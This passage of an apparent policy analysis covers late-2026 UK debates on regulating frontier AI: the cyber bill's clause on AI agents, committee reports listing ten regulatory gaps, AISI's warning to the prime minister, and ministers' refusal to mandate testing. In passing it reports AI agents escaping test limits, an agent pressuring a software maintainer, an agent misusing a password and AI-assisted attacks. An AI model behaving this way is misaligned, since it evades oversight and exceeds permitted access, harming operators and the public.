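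The duties would fall mainly on the water company, although the other two businesses know more about the agent.

| Business | What it would owe | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Water company | Security measures, incident reports and whatever the new regulations require | Its regulator |
| Software firm | What its contract promises; statutory duties if it counts as a managed service provider or a regulator designates it as a critical supplier | The water company, and in some cases a regulator |
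| Model developer | What its contract promises; statutory duties only if a regulator designates it or new regulations reach it | The software firm, and in some cases a regulator |

Whether the software firm counted as a managed service provider would depend partly on its access to the company's systems. It might well count if it maintained the agent every day from its own offices and could change those systems, but it probably should not if it sold the software and provided telephone support when something broke. Clement-Jones had proposed an amendment to clarify this distinction.

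The developer would probably have no duties to the regulator. The regulator could ask the water company why the model had used the password, but the company might not know, and the software firm might not either. Only the developer could examine the model's training or correct the same fault for its other customers. With a good contract, the water company might be able to demand help, but large developers usually write the contracts.

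In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It argued that those organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks. The committee was writing mainly about discrimination and privacy, but the water company would have the same problem. Fines could persuade the company to hide its passwords better, and might persuade it to choose a more reliable agent if it could tell which agents were reliable, but they would do little to make the American model more reliable.

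If the danger extended to national security, Lloyd's amendments would let ministers go further and order the water company to stop using the agent, as long as regulations had brought companies like it within the scheme. The developer would lose a customer and might then fix the model to win it back.

A supermarket chain using the same agent could fall outside these rules, because the NIS Regulations do not cover food retail, which Baroness Northover had proposed adding. An agent that stopped deliveries to hundreds of shops might do more harm than one that cut off water to a few streets, but the chain would have no duty under this regime to report it.

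### Could the clause reach foreign developers?

Two days before the Lords debated the clause, Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, published on the website UnHerd, that it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. Smith wrote that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect companies, test their platforms and make them test their own models, and could impose sanctions on any that refused. The government, by contrast, described the clause as narrow in scope.

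Smith's argument depends on the critical supplier rules. If an energy company or a data centre relies on an AI model, a regulator might treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, which could then give the developer duties under the new clause. An American developer would not be exempt, because the bill covers companies that serve Britain from abroad.

This is possible but would take several further decisions. A regulator would have to designate the developer, and under the bill as introduced it could do so only if the developer supplied a regulated organisation directly. The American developer in the water example sells to the software firm, so it could avoid designation unless that firm was a regulated managed service provider or the water company also bought something from the developer. The regulator would also have to show that a failure in the systems behind that supply could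 seriously affect the economy or daily life. This may be true of a model that controls half the country's water pumps but not of one that drafts a water company's letters.

Smith extended the argument to open-weight models, where it is much weaker. A Chinese laboratory that publishes a model online may never learn that a British power company is using it, and it is hard to see how the laboratory is supplying the company directly.

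Smith had a better point about discretion. Ministers will write the definitions later, so a future government could use the clause more boldly than this one intends. But the link to a compromise would still make the clause a poor basis for general testing of frontier models. OpenAI could release a model in Britain without showing it to AISI, and the clause would matter only when an agent built on the model might have harmed the systems the regime protects. The clause probably would not even have covered AISI's own incident, because neither AISI nor the software maintainer whom one agent pressured runs an essential service.

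Smith also warned that regulation could slow Britain's access to models it needs for cyber defence. The article cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The concern is reasonable, because people defending a network need the best tools as soon as attackers have them. But Britain had no frontier AI law that could have caused its delays, and its figure was only four percentage points lower than the EU's. In September 2026 it was the American government that kept new models from AISI.

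Smith was right that the government had left Parliament little time. MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill in June, and the government published the clause one week before the Lords debated it, at the last stage with much opportunity for changes. Smith expected that Monday's debate to be the only real chance for either House to examine the clause. MPs got another chance in November, although debates on Lords amendments are usually short.

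### The bill in December 2026

The Lords agreed to the clause on 26 October. MPs considered the Lords amendments on 24 November and made changes of their own, which peers were due to consider on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. The bill was therefore still not law in early December. MPs are unlikely to have removed the AI clause, because it was a government amendment and the government had a large majority in the Commons.

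Some peers still thought the whole bill too weak. On 16 November the Lords National Resilience Committee called for wider cyber security regulation and regulators with enough resources to enforce it. The bill had been in development for more than five years, as Martin (2026) noted in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

The rules on AI agents will take longer than the bill. If the bill became law before the end of 2026 and ministers opened a 12-week consultation in January, they would be reading the responses in April. They would then have to settle the definitions, draft the regulations and get Parliament's approval, so a water company would be unlikely to have new duties covering its AI agents before the second half of 2027.

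## Autumn 2026: MPs call for an AI safety bill and ministers decline

On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham told senior MPs that AI might soon advance faster than people could control it. Six days later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that forcing companies to submit their models for independent testing would be counterproductive. That autumn, two parliamentary committees had asked for AI legislation, and the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, wanted independent researchers to examine models before release. Burnham largely agreed with the critics about the danger, but ministers doubted that a British law would reduce it.

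### A promise to legislate "wherever necessary"

On 4 September 2026, the chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, about reports that several OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits in July. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

Ten days later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, said that a single AI regulator should have "the teeth to ensure enforcement". The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, so its bill would cover police forces and employers as well as AI developers such as OpenAI. The government had two months to respond and missed the deadline of 14 November.

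Sobel also wanted a ban on superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That refusal is fairly easy to defend, because there is no agreed test for superintelligence and a British ban could not stop companies from building it elsewhere. Neither reason applies to a law requiring companies to show AISI the models they sell to British customers.

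Narayan set out the government's position on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, but he added that no single country could deal with AI's challenges. He said companies and laboratories abroad were publishing increasingly capable models openly, which made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island".

He began the speech with the history of factory inspection. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little until the government appointed four inspectors in 1833. He concluded that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws. His example also supports the case for a bill, because the inspectors had an Act to enforce and a legal right to enter the mills, while AISI has no comparable powers.

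The promise committed him to very little, because he did not say what would make a law necessary. Sunak's ministers had also left their conditions for legislating vague in February 2024.

### Ten gaps

The Commons business committee began taking evidence the day after Narayan's speech. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials appeared last. The committee's Labour chair, Liam Byrne, said that companies could not have the freedom "to unleash dangers they cannot control" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

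The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The committee had seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. *Guardrails for growth* praises AISI and then lists three things voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Ministers had given the third the least attention. They had spent September recovering AISI's access to models, but access achieves little if a company can read AISI's findings and release the model anyway.

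The report identifies ten gaps in British arrangements. The right-hand column gives the position in late 2026.

| Gap | Position in Britain |
|---|---|
| 1. Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Companies choose their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments |
| 2. Statutory powers for access to models | AISI has to ask |
| 3. Independent verification of safety claims | AISI checks some claims, where the developer agrees |
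| 4. Controls on training, internal use and containment | A developer can use an unreleased model internally without telling AISI |
| 5. Safety evidence before release | No AI law requires a developer to produce any |
| 6. Mandatory incident reporting | Essential services must report cyber incidents; developers have no general duty to report what their models do |
| 7. Power to restrict or halt deployment | No regulator has a general power to stop a model because it is dangerous |
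| 8. Safeguards for irreversible release | Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies |
| 9. Liability and redress | Developers can often use contracts to pass liability to their customers |
| 10. Protection for whistleblowers | General employment law applies, with no scheme for staff of AI developers |

The first gap affects most of the others. A regulator would need a standard for halting a model, because without one the company could reasonably argue in court that the decision was arbitrary. Developers likewise cannot know which incidents to report until someone defines a serious one.

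Some of the gaps would also be easier for Britain to fill than others. It could require incident reports from any company that sells to British customers, but it would have much more trouble controlling what a company does with an unreleased model in a Californian data centre, or stopping a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model. The committee accepts that most of the leading developers of both closed and open models have their headquarters in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction.

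It therefore proposes combining five approaches: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The government should publish a strategy explaining how these would fit together. The plan is thorough, but it could repeat the mistake of 2025, when ministers added copyright to the frontier AI bill and then delayed the whole bill. Digital rights alone would involve most government departments. A short bill on access, incident reports and the power to halt a model would cover the second, sixth and seventh gaps, and ministers could introduce it without waiting for the rest.

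The committee also argues that safety rules would help the economy. It cites estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity, which would make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee says the country will gain this only if people trust AI enough to use it. That may be true, but the OECD figures estimate the benefits of using AI, not whether a testing law would increase its use. People might also distrust chatbots more because of wrong answers than because of catastrophic risk.

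By convention, ministers have two months to answer a select committee report, so their formal reply was due in mid-January 2027. Burnham and Reynolds answered parts of the report in public before then.

### Who should be able to halt a model?

If Parliament created a power to halt models, there would be good reasons to give it to a separate regulator rather than to AISI, even though AISI's scientists know the most about the risks.

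Companies let AISI attack their unreleased models and internal monitors because it cannot punish them for what it finds. British aviation separates investigation from enforcement for a similar reason. The Civil Aviation Authority can ground the fleet, while the Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed and does not assign blame, so pilots and airlines can be more open with its investigators. The separation is imperfect, because the regulator reads the investigators' reports, but it has worked well enough for decades.

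The second reason is that halting a model involves more than science. AISI can estimate how much a model would help someone plan a cyber-attack, but somebody else must decide whether that risk outweighs the model's value to hospitals and businesses. The committee says that such decisions must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. A regulator with published criteria and a right of appeal could decide individual cases under rules approved by Parliament. If a unit close to the prime minister's office decided them instead, an American company could plausibly call the decision political.

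But a new regulator would compete with AISI for the same scarce experts and might need years to become competent. It would also depend on AISI's evidence, so Parliament would have to decide what AISI must pass on and when. The human rights committee adds to the difficulty by wanting one regulator for all of AI. A body that handled both complaints about biased recruitment software and the release of frontier models would need to be much larger and could be distracted more easily.

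The power would let a regulator order a company to stop offering a model to British customers and fine it for refusing, but the regulator could not stop the company from using the model in California, where the danger of losing control of it might be greatest.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

In late November, attackers hit the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions to more than 20 million people. Burnham said investigations were continuing, but that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. The Prime Minister's Office said he had ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, a review of the lessons for other departments, and a rapid check of cyber defences across government.

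Burnham also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not give the underlying numbers, and victims may have become better at recognising AI or more willing to report it. A real increase is still plausible, because openly available models were only months behind closed ones in cyber skills.

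The government had not said which tools the attackers used, so it is hard to say whether a frontier AI law would have prevented the attack. A legal minimum standard for safeguards might have slowed the attackers down if they used a closed model with weak protections. If they used an open-weight model from abroad, British testing would have made little difference unless the law also applied to its developer.

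The attack exposed a gap in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which does not automatically cover government departments. Ministers offered an amendment committing them to review whether the rules should apply to government services. They also promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December.

### AISI's warning to the prime minister

Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November. The next day, AISI sent him a warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), signed by its directors, De Zoete and Burnikell. Burnham made it public on the Monday.

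The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. They believed, though they repeated that they were very unsure, that on the current course AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The letter also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

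The letter contains a judgement about the future, which AISI cannot test the way it tests a model's ability to attack a network. But Sunak founded the institute so that the government would not have to rely on companies for such judgements. The letter is also relevant to the conditions of February 2024. The first was that existing safeguards were inadequate, and the government's own experts had now more or less said they were. The condition that a law could significantly reduce the danger remained in dispute.

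The letter also makes pre-release testing look less complete than it did in 2024. If a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one, it makes the most important decisions internally, perhaps months before any release. A law that applied only from release would not cover those decisions. This is the fourth gap the committee identified, and one of the hardest for Britain to close alone.

### Burnham's four guardrails

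Burnham read from the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs that regularly questions the prime minister. Byrne published the transcript that evening in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham said he wanted to start "a new conversation about AI" and to set a firm limit that humans must remain in control.

Burnham proposed four guardrails for all countries. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check that developers are managing the risks, and he suggested these experts might work inside the companies. Developers should also build AI for uses such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

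The third guardrail is the most ambitious. Unlike AISI's testers, who usually work through an online connection, an expert inside the company could see how staff use unreleased models and whether managers act on warnings. The fourth guardrail, if taken seriously, would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which anyone can download and use for any purpose.

Byrne pointed out that the guardrails, which include incident reporting and independent checks, resembled his committee's proposals. But as Burnham described them, they include no power to halt a model and no legal right of access, so British experts would still need an invitation to examine models.

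Byrne then asked whether the companies would cooperate, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how it used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. "Even they are becoming worried," he said. If so, they might object less to a British law than Reynolds feared, although a company that wants governments to intervene may want one set of rules for everybody.

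Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Cabinet committees settle disagreements between departments, and the government had still been divided over its AI rules in October.

Burnham hoped to win international support through the G20 group of large economies. Britain would take over its presidency for 2027 after the Miami summit that December. He wanted members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, named after the city region he used to run, and AISI would publish proposed international standards before the summit. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes the United States and China, the two countries that lead in frontier AI. But its decisions need consensus, so either country could weaken or block the Compact.

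### Reynolds says no

The argument over compulsory testing intensified on the first weekend of December. On the Saturday, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, told the Doha Forum that developers should let independent researchers examine advanced models before their commercial release. She compared such examination with safety checks on aircraft and medicines and wanted it to cover open-weight models too, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She also contrasted worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion a year with AISI's £80 million. The first figure covers far more than frontier models, but spending on those models alone would still far exceed AISI's funding.

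Metreweli wanted independent evaluation to become an established requirement, which would not necessarily mean an Act of Parliament. Reynolds was asked about an Act the next morning on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*.

He objected on two grounds. First, a legal step might lose Britain access to the best models, which "would be counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). Second, companies develop these models in the United States and, somewhat later, in China, so "this is not something any one country could pass a law for". He accepted that people wanted "emotionally satisfying" steps. But he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

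Few of his critics would disagree with the last point. The business committee had said that no single approach was sufficient and had proposed a law as one of several measures.

Reynolds also used the access argument against laws that would slow the development of AI, which Britain could hardly do alone. When the interviewer asked about requiring companies to let someone test a model before they sold it in Britain, Reynolds said the argument applied to that as well. It does, but with less force, because many developers already let AISI test their models before release and have continued to launch in Britain.

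He instead proposed better preparation, work with other countries, and a "sovereign capability", meaning a stronger British AI industry that would reduce dependence on foreign models. A stronger industry would give Britain more control in the long run, since a developer based in London cannot easily escape British law, but it would do little about the American models that British companies and public services already use.

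Not all ministers sounded as worried as Burnham. Wes Streeting, the health secretary, described the risks of AI as largely "traditional challenges with modern technology". That phrase fits fraud and hacking quite well, but it poorly describes recursive self-improvement, which Burnham had called a dangerous tipping point less than a week earlier.

### Would a testing law cost Britain access to models?

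Reynolds's worry is reasonable in principle. An American company deciding whether to launch in Britain would weigh its British revenue against the burden of complying. For a company that already works with AISI, the test itself might take some staff time and delay the launch briefly. The company might worry more about the precedent. If twenty other countries each required their own test too, a launch could take months, so a company might resist the British law to discourage other countries from copying it.

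The research Smith cited from the Centre for the Governance of AI provides some evidence for it. Developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

Britain had no frontier AI law, so these figures do not show that regulation was the cause. Its 7% might partly reflect data protection law, online safety law, a shortage of computing capacity, or a company's decision to start with its largest market. OpenAI, for example, launched its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 but did not bring it to Britain or the EU until late February 2025, although Britain had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act.

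The EU's stricter rules may not explain the difference of about four releases in every hundred. The EU also has 24 official languages and special competition rules for the largest technology platforms, either of which could delay a launch. Among 100 releases, the difference between seven and eleven could also easily be chance.

A headline percentage also counts every case equally, so a week's delay to a minor update matters as much as the permanent absence of the best model for finding software flaws. Reynolds was mainly worried about the latter, and a study could address this by reporting how long each delay lasted and how capable the model was. To isolate the effect of the AI Act, researchers could compare EU releases before and after August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. They could also ask companies why they delayed or withheld models, though companies that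 dislike a law have a motive to blame it.

Taken at face value, the figures support a modest version of Reynolds's argument, that strict rules may delay some models. But 89% of releases still reached the EU on time, which offers little support for the idea that one testing requirement would keep frontier models out of Britain.

Britain had also lost access without passing any law, when the White House intervened in September. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal in October a big win for Britain. A testing law might make the next such dispute worse by forcing a company to disobey one of the two governments. This risk is the best argument for Reynolds's caution, though it has more to do with relations with Washington than with the companies' costs.

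Careful drafting could reduce the risk. The law could set a time limit for AISI's tests, after which the company could launch its model. It could accept tests by a trusted foreign institute, which would address the fear of twenty separate examinations. It could also let ministers waive the requirement when people defending British networks needed a model urgently. Reynolds did not say whether he would still object to a law with these provisions.

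### Can one country act alone?

Several governments have passed laws that bind frontier developers. Compulsory pre-release testing by AISI would go further than any of the laws below, none of which makes a company wait for a government test before releasing a model.

| Law | Main duties for developers of the most powerful models | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce the most serious risks, report serious incidents; the European Commission can demand access to a model and restrict or withdraw it | Duties in August 2025, enforcement a year later |
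| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Duties similar to California's, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That maximum is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

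Together, these laws address, to some extent, at least six of the ten gaps the business committee identified. The EU has powers of access and can halt models, Illinois will have independent verification, and California protects whistleblowers. All four laws require incident reports.

The governments behind them do have advantages that Britain lacks. The EU has about 450 million people, against Britain's 69 million, so leaving its market would cost a company far more. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, so the state's officials can reach their staff and records, and the companies cannot avoid its rules by refusing to sell there. None of the four is based in New York or Illinois, but both states are part of the companies' home market, and American courts can enforce the states' penalties.

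Illinois still complicates Reynolds's argument. It has about 13 million people, less than a fifth of Britain's population, and its legislature acted without waiting for the rest of the country. A company could in theory block users in Illinois, but it would have to explain to American customers why it had refused an audit.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so a British court could reach staff and property belonging to all three. Enforcement is harder against companies with no such presence. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan under the Online Safety Act in 2025, 4chan refused to pay and challenged the regulator in an American court.

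Ministers have also acted alone against foreign technology companies when they wanted to. In his October speech, Narayan boasted of banning the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. He also took credit for standing up to "the richest man in the world", evidently Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, and for announcing a social media ban for children under 16, which will mainly affect foreign companies. Reynolds could reply that losing a social network would hurt Britain less than losing a frontier model, but that repeats his argument about access and gives no separate reason to think Britain cannot legislate.

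His second argument is therefore correct about stopping AI development worldwide but mostly wrong about regulating the sale of models in Britain. Ministers could start with the duties companies already have elsewhere. A developer that sends California a report within 15 days could send the same report to London at almost no cost, and would have little reason to withdraw from Britain over it. Compulsory testing is riskier because no other government on the list requires it, but that is a weak reason to refuse the duties companies already meet elsewhere.

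### Would a Manchester Compact replace a British law?

An international agreement would answer Reynolds's first objection better than any British law could. If the United States, China, the EU and Britain all required the same test, a company would gain little by avoiding Britain. An agreement might also reach training and internal use, which British law could not easily reach.

But the G20 cannot make law, and its leaders usually issue non-binding statements. A Compact of that kind would resemble the Bletchley and Seoul texts, with more governments behind it. Companies would face political pressure to comply but no penalty for refusing. In the same week as Reynolds's interview, King Charles presented another set of voluntary principles, which Google, Nvidia and OpenAI had agreed to. Britain had no means of enforcing these or the many earlier promises from AI companies.

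A binding treaty would go further, but it would still need a British Act, because treaties do not change UK law until Parliament legislates. After Britain joined the international ban on chemical weapons, for example, Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which made possessing them a crime and gave inspectors powers to enter premises. An AI treaty with inspections would need a similar Act to let experts into Google DeepMind's offices.

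The choice between an agreement and a law is mostly about which comes first. By negotiating first, ministers would avoid writing rules that they soon had to change, and would not annoy the American government while asking for its support. But a published British bill would show other countries what "independent verification" meant in practice, including who could enter a laboratory and what they could ask to see. Parliament could also pass a short Act now and leave the technical standards to secondary legislation, which ministers could revise once the G20 had agreed.

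According to Business Quarter, Burnham wants to keep the option of introducing protections at home before the negotiations finish. Reynolds rejected compulsory testing but did not rule out all such protections.

Britain's record with AI treaties gives some reason to doubt that a domestic law would follow quickly. In September 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, the first binding international treaty on AI, but had not ratified it by mid-November 2026. G20 leaders usually meet near the end of a presidency, so they might agree the Manchester Compact in late 2027. If ministers waited until then to begin a 12-week consultation, and a bill took the usual year or so to pass, it would become law in early 2029 at the earliest, a few months before the latest possible date for the next general election.
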